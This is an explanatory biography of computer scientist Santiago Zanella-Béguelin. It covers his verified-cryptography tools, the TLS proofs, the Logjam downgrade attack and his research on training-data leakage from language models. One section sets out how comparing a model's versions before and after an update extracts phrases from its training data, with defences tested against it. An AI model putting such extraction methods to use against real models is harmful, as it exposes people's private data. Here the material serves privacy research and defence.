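# Santiago Zanella-Béguelin: from verified cryptography to machine-learning privacy and security at Microsoft

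## Who is Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, and where has the career led?

Santiago Zanella-Béguelin is a computer scientist at Microsoft who works on cryptography, formal verification, and the privacy and security of machine learning. Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a program or design has a stated property. With colleagues in France and Spain, he built some of the first tools that apply it to the security proofs of encryption and signature schemes. Experts had relied on some published proofs in this field for years before finding errors in them. Since about 2019 he has mostly studied what machine-learning models reveal about their training data and, more recently, how to stop an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) from obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads.

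### From Rosario to Madrid

Zanella-Béguelin received a computer science degree from the National University of Rosario, Argentina, in 2006, according to *Santiago Zanella*, a staff page at the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, where he later worked. His old homepage, *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, lists two early papers on formal verification. In the first, for a 2005 workshop, he verified the GlobalPlatform Card Specification, an industry standard for managing smart card applications. He used the B method, in which software is developed from a mathematical specification through steps that each require a proof. In the second, from 2006, he, Gustavo Betarte and Carlos Luna formally specified the security model of MIDP 2.0, the Java platform on which many mobile phones of the time ran downloaded programs.

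Both papers translated rules that an industry had written in prose into mathematics. In the year he graduated, he began a doctorate on what it means for a cryptographic scheme to be secure and how a machine could check the argument that it is. Gilles Barthe supervised him at the Sophia Antipolis centre of INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science, where he belonged to the Everest and Marelle teams.

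Everest is the name of two separate efforts, and Zanella-Béguelin has a connection with both. INRIA's Everest was a research team of the 2000s. Microsoft Research and its partners launched Project Everest about a decade later to build verified software for secure web connections. Readers who see "Everest" in a biography need to check the date to tell which one it refers to.

Zanella received his doctorate from the École nationale supérieure des mines de Paris, according to both the title page of his thesis, Zanella Béguelin's *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (2010), and IMDEA's own staff page. He defended it on 9 December 2010 at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The degree is easy to credit to the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, where he spent the last year of his doctorate. Barthe moved there first, and the title slide of an April 2009 workshop talk, Zanella,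 Barthe and colleagues' *CertiCrypt* (2009), lists Barthe in Madrid and Zanella at INRIA in France. Zanella followed in November 2009. When IMDEA reported a prize for the thesis in March 2012, it wrote that he had "completed his PhD at the IMDEA Software Institute", which is fair as a description of where he was working.

Nick Benton and Cédric Fournet, two of the seven jurors besides the supervisor, came from Microsoft Research. By 2009 Zanella-Béguelin already listed the Microsoft Research–INRIA Joint Centre as an affiliation, and he worked there with a team on secure distributed computing and its proofs.

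The thesis presents CertiCrypt, a framework for writing cryptographic proofs that a computer can check. The thesis won the 2011 dissertation award of the European Association on Programming Languages and Systems (EAPLS), given for the most original and influential contribution to its area by a new doctor from a European institution. The paper on EasyCrypt, a more automated successor to CertiCrypt, won the best paper award at CRYPTO 2011, one of the main conferences in cryptography (IMDEA Software Institute, *Gilles Barthe and Santiago Zanella win "Best Paper Award" at CRYPTO 2011*, 2011). The two awards, given within about a year, are some evidence that this line of work had reached both programming-language researchers and cryptographers.

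Zanella-Béguelin worked constantly with Barthe and Benjamin Grégoire of INRIA in these years, and Sylvain Heraud and Federico Olmedo co-wrote many of the papers. Boris Köpf, a less frequent co-author, joined Barthe, Olmedo and Zanella-Béguelin for a 2012 paper on proving differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Köpf now also works at Microsoft and leads a project with Zanella-Béguelin.

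### Microsoft, from protocols to machine learning

After Madrid, Zanella-Béguelin worked as a research engineer at Inria Rocquencourt, near Paris, and then moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, according to the short biography in Researchr's *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, a profile that academic conferences reuse. The biography has no dates, so the year of the move to Microsoft is unconfirmed. It can hardly be earlier than 2012, because Zanella-Béguelin still introduced himself as a postdoctoral fellow in Madrid on his old homepage, which listed two papers due to appear that year.

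His publications show much more clearly when he changed subject than when he changed employer. In the bibliography *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, the papers from 2014 to 2020 are mostly about internet protocols and the code that implements them. The first, *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (as it is)* (2014), covers the opening exchange of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Work on a newer version of TLS followed in 2016, and then two collections of verified cryptographic code, EverCrypt in 2019 and HACL×N in 2020. Fournet, the former juror, was one of his main colleagues on this work, along with Markulf Kohlweiss at Microsoft Research and Karthikeyan Bhargavan at Inria.

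*Analyzing Privacy Loss in Updates of Natural Language Models*, his first paper on machine learning, also appeared in 2019. The two lines of work overlapped for about a year, and the bibliography has no further titles on verified cryptographic code after 2020. He stayed involved in the older community for a time, serving on the programme committee of POPL 2021, a leading conference on programming languages. Privacy was not an entirely new subject for him, since his differential-privacy paper with Köpf had come out seven years earlier, though it concerned proofs about programs, not language models.

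Zanella-Béguelin wrote most of the machine-learning papers with a stable group. In ML Anthology's *Zanella-Beguelin, Santiago*, which covers conference and journal papers from 2021 to 2026, recurring co-authors include Shruti Tople, Andrew Paverd, Köpf, Lukas Wutschitz and Ahmed Salem. The most regular co-author outside Microsoft is Antti Honkela, a specialist in differential privacy at the University of Helsinki. The work on AI agents grew out of the same group. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which appeared in May 2025, shares most of these co-authors and adds Manuel Costa, Aashish Kolluri and Mark Russinovich. Zanella-Béguelin still works on privacy as well as agents, and has two papers at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, one on differential privacy and the other on agents.

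His place in the company has also changed, at least on paper. Microsoft Research's *Azure Research* (2019), a group page last modified on 20 October 2025, lists him among 21 people in the Azure Research – Security and Privacy team. The team was once the Cambridge laboratory's Confidential Computing group, which is named for the practice of protecting data even while a machine is processing it. It is now part of the Azure Office of the CTO, in Microsoft's cloud business. Fournet, Köpf, Costa, Tople and Paverd are also listed as members. The page includes software from both halves of his career: HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic algorithms, and Privacy Estimates, a library for measuring how much a machine-learning system reveals about its training data.

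Other profiles differ from that page. The biography on Researchr places Zanella-Béguelin in the "Confidential Computing and Constructive Security groups at Microsoft Research Cambridge", and SIGPLAN's *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, a profile on the site of a 2026 conference, has the same wording. Both sites draw on one general profile from an account he opened in October 2015. Researchers don't have to update these profiles, so the text may be older than the conference. Microsoft's own page is better evidence of his team.

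The most recent source for his job title is Microsoft's *Santiago Zanella-Béguelin*, an author page on a company site for software developers, which lists him as "Principal Researcher, Microsoft". The only article on that page, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, is dated 16 June 2026, and its acknowledgements list Köpf and Zanella-Béguelin as project leads for the work on agent security. He was therefore still working on this subject at Microsoft in mid-2026. Neither the author page nor the article lists a team, so it is unclear whether he is still in the group described on the October 2025 page, though there is no sign that he has left it.

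### Proof assistants and security games

Zanella-Béguelin's later work builds on two ideas from the doctoral years. One is the proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs that the computer checks step by step. Zanella-Béguelin used Coq, since renamed Rocq.

A correct proof about a program can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. But long proofs written by hand often contain gaps. Proof assistants address this by splitting the work between two layers, as Zanella Béguelin explains in the thesis. The outer layer, the proof engine, helps a person find a proof. The person states a theorem and applies commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler goals and supplies a proof that together they imply the original. For example, if the goal is "A and B", a tactic can let the user prove A and B separately. Once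 no goals remain, the engine writes out the full argument as a proof object. The inner layer, a small program called the kernel, then checks every elementary step of that object from scratch, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted if the kernel is sound.

A reader of the result needs to trust only the kernel and the wording of the theorem. People have to check the wording, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. By 2010, other researchers had used proof assistants on the Four Colour theorem, an optimising compiler and an operating system. Zanella Béguelin (2010) says in the defence slides, which share the thesis's title, that verification is automatic but constructing the proof is time-consuming.

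A proof assistant is no use, though, until someone has said exactly what there is to prove, and "this encryption scheme is secure" is too vague. For a long time the practical test was to publish a scheme, wait for someone to attack it, patch it and wait again. That test could never show that a scheme was secure, however long it went unbroken. The same slides mention that the Merkle–Hellman cryptosystem was broken after five years and Chor–Rivest after ten.

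Cryptographers replaced the waiting with the security game, a precisely defined experiment in which an attacker interacts with a system and wins by breaking a stated property. The standard example in the thesis is a game for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. A challenger and an attacker play the game as follows.

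1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the attacker.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, encrypts the message *m*_b and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which of the two messages it was, by naming a bit *b′*.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is how far the attacker departs from that:

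Advantage = | Pr[*b′* = *b*] − 1/2 |

An attacker who guesses right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. The scheme is secure, in this sense, if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, a number that typically sets the length of the keys. An advantage is negligible if, as this parameter grows, it eventually falls below one over any polynomial.

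Any scheme that satisfies the definition must use fresh randomness whenever it encrypts, although this requirement isn't explicit in the definition. If a scheme always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, an attacker could encrypt *m*₀ with the public key, compare the result with the challenge and win every time.

The rules also set what the attacker may do, and a proof covers only attackers who follow them. In the game above, the attacker cannot request any decryptions. A tougher version lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge, and a scheme that is secure in the first game can fail in the second. Games are also used outside encryption. In 2023, Zanella-Béguelin and several Microsoft colleagues used them to organise the study of privacy attacks on machine learning. In these games, the hidden coin can decide whether one person's record goes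 into a model's training data.

Cryptographers can't list every efficient attacker, so they usually prove that all of them fail by using a reduction. They take an arbitrary winning attacker and show how to use it as a component in solving a mathematical problem that specialists believe to be intractable. If that belief is right and the reduction contains no mistake, no such attacker exists. A proof assistant can check the reduction for mistakes. In the thesis, the four steps of the game become a five-line program that makes a random choice in the middle and calls the attacker as a procedure, so a claim about security becomes a claim about how a program behaves.

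## How did Zanella-Béguelin help make cryptography checkable by machine?

In the mid-2000s, several leading cryptographers warned that their field was publishing security proofs faster than anyone could check them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues quoted some of these warnings at the start of their 2009 talk. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway thought many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable". Shai Halevi wrote, "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify", and added that some published proofs were wrong as a result. Halevi also argued in 2005 that cryptographers needed a tool to check proofs for them. In the thesis, Zanella-Béguelin presents CertiCrypt as a first step towards that tool.

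Bellare and Rogaway's own encryption scheme, OAEP, is an example of the problem. OAEP mixes a message with fresh random bits, then applies a function that anyone can compute but only the key holder can undo, usually RSA. They published it with a proof in 1994, and for years people took the proof to cover the tougher security game, in which the attacker can request decryptions. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it did not, and that no proof of the usual kind could work for every function the design allowed. By then OAEP was in a widely used RSA standard.

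Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues proved the scheme secure the same year under a stronger assumption about the function. The original assumption was that nobody can recover the whole input from the output. The new one, partial-domain one-wayness, is that nobody can recover even a particular part of the input. For RSA, the second assumption follows from the first, so the version in use was still secure.

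In *Beyond Provable Security* (2011), Barthe, Grégoire, Yassine Lakhnech and Zanella-Béguelin checked a proof under this assumption by machine and fixed "minor glitches" in the published proofs. The glitches did not break OAEP, but they had remained through a decade of extra scrutiny, in a proof that experts already knew had gone wrong once.

### Games as programs

A proof of this kind usually starts from the security game and changes it a little at a time, until it reaches a game that the attacker plainly can't win. Each change must leave the attacker's chances unchanged or shift them by a small, known amount. In a pen-and-paper proof, the author may justify a change in one line. *Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2009) presented a way to make Coq check every change.

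CertiCrypt users write each game in a small programming language. They don't specify the attacker's code, only which variables it may read or write. CertiCrypt tracks how much computation a program uses, so "efficient attacker" has an exact definition in Coq.

CertiCrypt compares two games using a relational logic, which proves statements about a pair of programs rather than a single program, as ordinary program logics do. A typical statement is that if both programs start with the same inputs, a chosen output has the same probability distribution in each. The attacker's code can stay unknown because the same code runs in both games and behaves the same way if it receives the same information.

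Users rarely have to argue at this level, because many changes in cryptographic proofs are the same ones a compiler makes to speed up a program. For example, it may replace a procedure call with the procedure's body, delete code whose result is never used, or move an instruction earlier. The team proved once that these transformations preserve a program's behaviour, so users can apply them by name.

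### A worked example

The thesis introduces the method with ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme. ElGamal works in a finite group, a finite set with a multiplication in which the product of any two elements is also in the set. The group has a prime number *q* of elements, each a power of one fixed element *g*.

To make a key pair, the receiver picks a random number *x*, keeps it secret and publishes gˣ. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender picks a fresh random number *y* and sends two elements, gʸ and gˣʸ × *m*. The sender computes gˣʸ by raising the public key to the power *y*. The receiver computes it by raising gʸ to the power *x*, then divides the second element by it to recover *m*.

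An eavesdropper sees gˣ and gʸ, and only gˣʸ hides the message. The proof therefore assumes that no efficient program, given gˣ and gʸ, can distinguish gˣʸ from gᶻ, where *z* is an unrelated random number. This is called the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption.

Suppose an attacker does well in the basic game from the previous section, where it picks two messages and guesses which one the challenger encrypted. The proof uses that attacker to build a program, the distinguisher, that attacks the DDH assumption.

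1. The distinguisher receives gˣ, gʸ and a third element, which is either gˣʸ or gᶻ. It has to work out which.
2. It gives gˣ to the attacker as a public key, and the attacker returns two messages.
3. It tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, multiplies it by the third element, and gives the attacker the result along with gʸ.
4. If the attacker guesses the right message, the distinguisher answers "gˣʸ". Otherwise it answers "gᶻ".

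If the third element is gˣʸ, the attacker is playing the real ElGamal game, and the distinguisher answers "gˣʸ" exactly as often as the attacker wins. If it is gᶻ, the attacker has nothing to go on. Multiplying a uniformly random element by a message gives another uniformly random element, whichever message it was. The attacker's guess is then right with probability exactly 1/2. The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between the two cases:

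DDH advantage = | Pr[the attacker wins the ElGamal game] − 1/2 |

The right-hand side is also the attacker's advantage against ElGamal. An efficient attacker with more than a negligible advantage would therefore break the DDH assumption.

In CertiCrypt, the same argument uses three intermediate games, and short tactic scripts justify most of the steps. The step that removes the message depends on a lemma about groups that the team proved separately. CertiCrypt also proves automatically that the distinguisher is efficient if the attacker is, a point that is easy to omit from a proof on paper.

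The theorem covers only the basic game, and ElGamal is not secure in the tougher one. An attacker can multiply the second half of the challenge by a known element, request the decryption of the result, and divide the answer by the same element to get the message. If someone found a fast way to solve the DDH problem in a particular group, the proof would still be correct but would no longer give any assurance that ElGamal is secure in that group.

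### When two games differ only rarely

Some proofs need changes that the attacker could notice, but only in unusual cases. Hashed ElGamal, a variant in the thesis, hides the message with a hash of gˣʸ instead of gˣʸ itself. The proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random answer to each new query and the same answer to a repeated query. The proof then replaces the hash of gˣʸ with an unrelated random string, which the attacker can detect only by querying the oracle on gˣʸ.

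The failure-event lemma covers such cases. Suppose games G1 and G2 behave identically unless an event F occurs. Then for any event A, such as the attacker winning:

| Pr[G1 : A] − Pr[G2 : A] | ≤ Pr[G2 : F]

Here Pr[G1 : A] is the probability that A happens when game G1 runs. Runs without F contribute equally to both probabilities, so any difference between them comes from runs with F. In CertiCrypt, the user marks F with a flag that the program sets at the points where the two games diverge.

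The proof still has to show that F is unlikely. If the attacker ever asks for the hash of gˣʸ, that element is in its list of queries, so another program can run the attacker and pick one of its queries at random. If the attacker makes at most *q*_H queries, this program finds gˣʸ with probability at least Pr[F] / *q*_H. Specialists believe that computing gˣʸ from gˣ and gʸ is hard (the computational Diffie–Hellman problem), so F must be rare.

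The factor *q*_H matters in practice because, for an attacker who makes a billion queries, the theorem only limits the advantage to a billion times the chance of solving the hard problem. Users may need longer keys to compensate. OAEP has a similar weakness. Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, points out that the standard proof for OAEP with RSA isn't tight, so the level of security it guarantees at practical key sizes "is not very high". Checking a proof by machine doesn't make it tighter, which is why the thesis calculates exact bounds on the attacker's success, where many proofs only show that it is negligible. For the Full-Domain Hash signature scheme, it checks the original proof and then a second one with a better bound.

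The random oracle is also an idealisation. No real hash function is truly random, so the proof can't rule out an attack that exploits the inner workings of the hash function in use.

### EasyCrypt and its users

CertiCrypt required users to write proofs in Coq, which few cryptographers could do. Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2011) presented EasyCrypt in *Computer-Aided Security Proofs for the Working Cryptographer* to avoid this requirement. The user writes a proof sketch with the sequence of games and some hints about how each one relates to the next. EasyCrypt works out which logical formulas must be true for the sketch to be valid and sends them to SMT solvers, programs that can settle many such formulas without human help.

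EasyCrypt requires users to trust more software than Coq does. A small kernel checks every step of a Coq proof, but a solver is a large program, and a bug in the solver or in EasyCrypt could let a false step through. Originally, EasyCrypt could compile a finished sketch into a CertiCrypt proof for Coq to check. Later versions removed this feature, so users now rely on EasyCrypt and its solvers. Barthe and colleagues judged EasyCrypt "significantly easier to use" than its predecessors and a plausible candidate for adoption by working cryptographers.

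Most of the earlier case studies were schemes with published proofs. In an early test on something new, Barthe, David Pointcheval and Zanella-Béguelin used the tool in 2012 to prove the security of ZAEP, an encryption scheme of their own. Pointcheval was one of the cryptographers who had repaired the OAEP proof in 2001, and he had sat on the jury for Zanella-Béguelin's thesis.

Formosa Crypto, a project that develops tools for verified cryptography, still uses EasyCrypt, together with Jasmin, a language for writing fast cryptographic code. Researchers have applied both to ML-KEM, a standard method, designed to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key. They proved that the ML-KEM specification is secure, under an assumption about a problem on lattices, and that two implementations compute exactly what it prescribes. They also proved that the code's running time doesn't depend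 on its secrets, which prevents a common way of stealing keys. The *ML-KEM libjade* repository from pq-code-package offers code of this kind for common desktop and server processors. Its developers call it production-ready and say that industry is adopting it.

A 2025 extension to EasyCrypt helps verify hand-optimised assembly code, which is hard to reason about line by line. A person proves one implementation correct, and the tool automatically checks that versions for other processors compute the same function. This avoids much repeated work, because each new chip tends to need its own version.

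### From encryption schemes to TLS

A proof about one encryption scheme covers only a small part of what happens when a browser connects to a website. In TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, the two sides first negotiate which algorithms to use. They may also resume an old session or use the same long-term key with several algorithms. Algorithms that are secure on their own can be insecure when used together.

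Researchers at Microsoft and Inria had already written miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that can talk to ordinary browsers and servers. In *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (as it is)*, from 2014, Bhargavan, Fournet, Kohlweiss, Alfredo Pironti, Pierre-Yves Strub and Zanella-Béguelin proved the security of the miTLS handshake, including negotiation and resumption. Their model of the protocol was about 3,600 lines of working code, whereas most earlier proofs had used a simplified description. They wrote a 3,000-line EasyCrypt proof for the part that uses RSA, covering the standard defences against a 1998 attack in which a server's responses to malformed messages help the attacker decrypt a genuine one.

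Their definitions allowed for servers that support both weak and strong algorithms, but guaranteed security only for connections that used strong ones. A year later, Zanella-Béguelin and thirteen co-authors published Logjam, an attack that forces a connection to use weak parameters without either side noticing.

### Logjam

Logjam exploits weak cryptography left over from the 1990s, when US export rules limited some cryptography to 512-bit keys. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), an updated version of the 2015 paper, that many servers still supported this "export-grade" option for old clients, though modern browsers never requested it.

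An attacker who controls the network between the two sides can change the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade Diffie–Hellman, a method of agreeing on a key that uses a large prime number. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it. The signature doesn't cover the name of the option, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman, and the browser accepts it.

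At the end of the handshake, each side checks that both saw the same messages. To forge this check, the attacker has to compute the shared key before the browser times out. That means solving a discrete logarithm, which is finding *b* from g^b. This took a lot of computation for a 512-bit prime, but nearly all of the work depends only on the prime, not on the individual connection. Adrian and colleagues found that two primes accounted for 92.3% of the popular sites that supported the export option. After about a week of computing for each prime, they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

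The team also found ways around the seventy-second delay, which is a long time for a browser to wait. Firefox would wait indefinitely if the attacker kept sending it harmless warning messages. Microsoft's TLS library used the same secret *b* for two hours, so an attacker could solve the problem once and use the answer on later connections.

In their March 2015 scan, 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported the export option. The team also estimated that a government had the resources for the same computation on 1024-bit primes, which were then in everyday use. Breaking a single 1024-bit prime would have let it passively read traffic to 18% of popular HTTPS sites. Breaking a second would have exposed 66% of a common type of VPN server. These estimates are less certain than the 512-bit results because the team didn't run the 1024-bit computation. The major browsers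 responded to Logjam by refusing short primes. In workshop slides, Bhargavan warned engineers that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

Logjam didn't contradict the 2014 theorem, because a connection with a 512-bit prime doesn't meet its conditions. But web users couldn't tell whether their connection met them. In 2016 Zanella-Béguelin, Bhargavan and others published a formal definition of resistance to such downgrades and used it to analyse several protocols, including a draft of TLS 1.3.

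### Project Everest

Project Everest began in 2016 with the aim of replacing all the software behind HTTPS. The team wrote most of the new code in F*, a programming language in which a function's type can describe exactly what the function must do. A solver helps check the code against that description. The team could then translate the checked code into C, so ordinary software could use it at full speed.

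Zanella-Béguelin worked on several parts of the project. In a 2017 paper, he and his colleagues proved that their implementation of the TLS 1.3 record layer, which encrypts data once the handshake is over, is secure if the underlying ciphers are. They also calculated how much data a connection can safely send before changing its key. In a 2020 paper, he, Jonathan Protzenko, Bryan Parno and others described EverCrypt, a library that offers many verified algorithms through a single interface and picks a suitable version for the computer it runs on. It had more than 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs.

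The project's algorithms spread more widely than its TLS software. Firefox and the Linux kernel adopted code from the project's HACL* library. A browser maker can swap in one verified function much more easily than it can replace its entire TLS library. But the surrounding code is then usually unverified, and mistakes can occur at the interface between the two.

Kobeissi (2026) documents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two newer cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification.

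## What did the later research show about private data leaking from language models?

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes recover those parts. From 2019, Zanella-Béguelin and his colleagues at Microsoft studied how much text leaks this way and how to measure the leakage. Much of this work relies on differential privacy, the subject of his 2012 paper with Köpf.

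### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes a statistic about its patients, or a model trained on their records. Differential privacy requires that changing one patient's record would make little difference to the probability of any result. Formally, a randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs:

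Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With an epsilon (ε) of 0.1, one record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. With an epsilon of 4, the limit is about 55 times. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often one in 100,000.

The definition of differential privacy compares two runs of the same program, which suits CertiCrypt's relational logic. In *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy* (2012), Barthe, Köpf and colleagues extended that logic to track how far apart two output distributions can get, using a multiplicative factor and an additive term that correspond to e^ε and δ.

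The team built the logic into a tool called CertiPriv and produced the first machine-checked proofs of two standard methods. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to a numerical answer. The exponential mechanism picks an option at random but favours better ones. CertiPriv could also handle algorithms that use no standard method, which earlier tools couldn't because they only combined ready-made parts. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* later extended the logic to harder cases.

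These proofs were about short algorithms. To train a neural network with differential privacy, engineers usually use DP-SGD, which limits how much each record can influence a training step and then adds random noise. The noise protects the records but tends to make the model less accurate.

### Comparing two versions of a model

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020), first released in December 2019, was Zanella-Béguelin's first machine-learning paper. It considers an attacker who can query the versions of a model from before and after an update. Getting access to both is often easy. For example, a phone may still have last month's predictive keyboard, and if a company trains a public model further on its own emails, anyone can download the original for comparison.

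The attacker looks for phrases that the update made more likely, using a differential score:

Differential score = sum over the words of (new probability − old probability)

Each probability is for the next word, given the words before it. Suppose the old model gives the words of a three-word phrase probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the new model gives them 0.11, 0.62 and 0.85. The increases of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80 add up to a score of 1.5 out of a possible 3. A second version of the score divides each increase by the old probability, which gives more weight to words to which the old model gave low probabilities.

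A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, far too many to score. The attacker instead builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings.

The team first tested the attack with canaries, artificial records planted in the training data to measure leakage. One was "NASA used deadly carbon devices". Canaries made of rare words stood out even when they accounted for only about one in a million training tokens (words or pieces of words).

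In a test on real text, the team trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. They then added 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics and retrained the model. Given the prompt "Turkey", the attack returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the updated model alone didn't find the phrase in the top 10,000 results.

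The search missed the phrase without that one-word prompt, but unprompted searches still revealed the topic of the new data. For example, after an update with messages about ice hockey, one of the top results was "National Hockey League champions". Some high-scoring phrases never occurred in the training data, so an attacker can't assume that every result is quoted from it.

The attack also works when a company deletes a user's data and retrains its model, because the attacker can look for phrases that became less likely. A deletion request can therefore expose the data the user wanted removed if someone still has the old model.

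Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested several defences:

- **Adding harmless data to the same update** made almost no difference when they retrained the model from scratch, even when they added as much as the original dataset contained.
- **Training again on public data** before releasing the model helped much more. One canary's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26.
- **Showing only the most likely next words** also reduced leakage, but this requires the company to control access to the updated model.
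- **Differential privacy** stopped the attack on canaries but badly damaged the model. Its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12% with an epsilon of 5, and to 13% with an epsilon of 111.

The damaged models mostly predicted very common words, so it isn't surprising that they no longer produced the canary. The models were also tiny by today's standards, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy now.

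### Privacy attacks as games

By 2022, researchers had described many privacy attacks in slightly different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) organised these attacks as security games, like those in cryptography, in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey). In the basic game, membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data.

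1. The challenger draws a training dataset from a population of records.
2. It tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that dataset or draw a fresh one from the population.
3. It trains a model on the dataset.
4. The attacker receives the model and the chosen record, and guesses where the record came from.

Membership in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a certain infection, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they had it. The attacker's advantage in guessing membership is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

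Other games cover attackers who want to fill in a missing detail of a record, reconstruct a whole record or learn a statistic about the population. In the game for differential privacy, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and has to tell which one the challenger used.

Salem and colleagues then used reductions to show which protections imply others. Protection in the differential-privacy game implies protection against membership inference and reconstruction, but not against learning statistics about the population. A model that resists membership inference may still allow reconstruction, because the reconstruction game assumes an attacker who already knows every other training record.

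The games can also show what an attack's success measures. In one earlier version of membership inference, the training records came from one population and the non-members from another, as if from two hospitals. An attacker could win by recognising the hospital, without recognising any individual record. The team proved that the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of the advantages from recognising the population and from recognising individual records. They thought a tool like EasyCrypt could check this proof. Many other privacy proofs would be harder to check, because they involve continuous noise and the existing tools often assume discrete outcomes.

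The group also ran MICO, a public competition in membership inference. Separately, Zanella-Béguelin and others found that differential privacy reduced a language model's leakage of personal information, such as names, but didn't eliminate it.

### Estimating epsilon from attacks

A known result limits the attacker's advantage in the differential-privacy game:

Advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

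If delta is negligible, an epsilon of 0.1 means the attacker guesses right at most 52.5% of the time. With an epsilon of 4, a common choice in practice, the limit is 98%, which is a weak guarantee. Real attacks are often much less accurate than the limit allows, because the proof also covers extremely powerful attackers.

A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, and an attack can give a lower limit. Suppose an attack correctly flags 60% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members. Differential privacy requires the 60% to be at most e^ε times the 20%, plus delta. If delta is 0, then e^ε is at least 3, so epsilon is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The same argument applied to the attack's "non-member" answers, which it gives for 80% of non-members and 40% of members, gives only ln 2, or about 0.7. Epsilon must satisfy both limits, so the larger one applies.

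In practice, an attack's error rates have to be estimated from trials, and each trial normally requires training a new model. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to learn more from the same number of trials.

They give an example with 200 trials, in which an attack misses 35 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. Earlier methods calculated a range for each error rate separately and took the most extreme combinations, which gives a 90% interval for epsilon of 0.295 to 1.489 in this example. But both rates are unlikely to be at the extremes of their ranges at once. The Bayesian method calculates how probable each pair of error rates is, given the results, and adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that a given epsilon allows. This narrows the interval to between 0.522 and 1.268.

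In tests on text and image classifiers, the intervals were 34–40% narrower than with the usual method. The team also saved computation by testing many records on each model. This worked well for models trained with differential privacy, where the tests often needed 100 times fewer models, but less well for models trained without it.

For an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 10, the team's interval was 0.005 to 0.17 for typical records and 0.15 to 6.4 for the most vulnerable ones. These estimates apply only to the attack the team ran, and a better attack could reveal more.

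*Beyond Membership* (2025), by Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, describes later work on stronger attacks and on tests that need less computation. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who can design the whole dataset comes close to the proven limit on leakage. This suggests the large gap between that limit and the leakage found in ordinary tests comes mainly from weaker attackers, not loose proofs. Other researchers have since developed tests that need only one training run, though these may detect less leakage.

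Pradhan and colleagues include one of the inventors of the Bayesian method, but it hasn't become their default choice. They use a 2023 method from Nasr's group, which relies on the known effect of Gaussian noise on an attacker's errors.

### What the usual guarantee leaves out

*Beyond Membership*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, is about an ambiguity in the definition of differential privacy. Two datasets can "differ in one record" because one has an extra record (add/remove) or because the contents of one record differ (substitute). Most differential privacy software, including the popular library Opacus, uses the add/remove version.

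The add/remove comparison suits an attacker who wants to know whether someone is in the data. But if the attacker already knows that a colleague is in a medical dataset and wants to learn the diagnosis, the relevant comparison is between two datasets with different diagnoses for that person, which is a substitution.

Substituting a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the general guarantee is weaker. An add/remove epsilon of 4 becomes a substitution epsilon of 8, with a larger delta, and the factor e^ε rises from about 55 to almost 3,000. A direct calculation for a particular training method can give a tighter limit.

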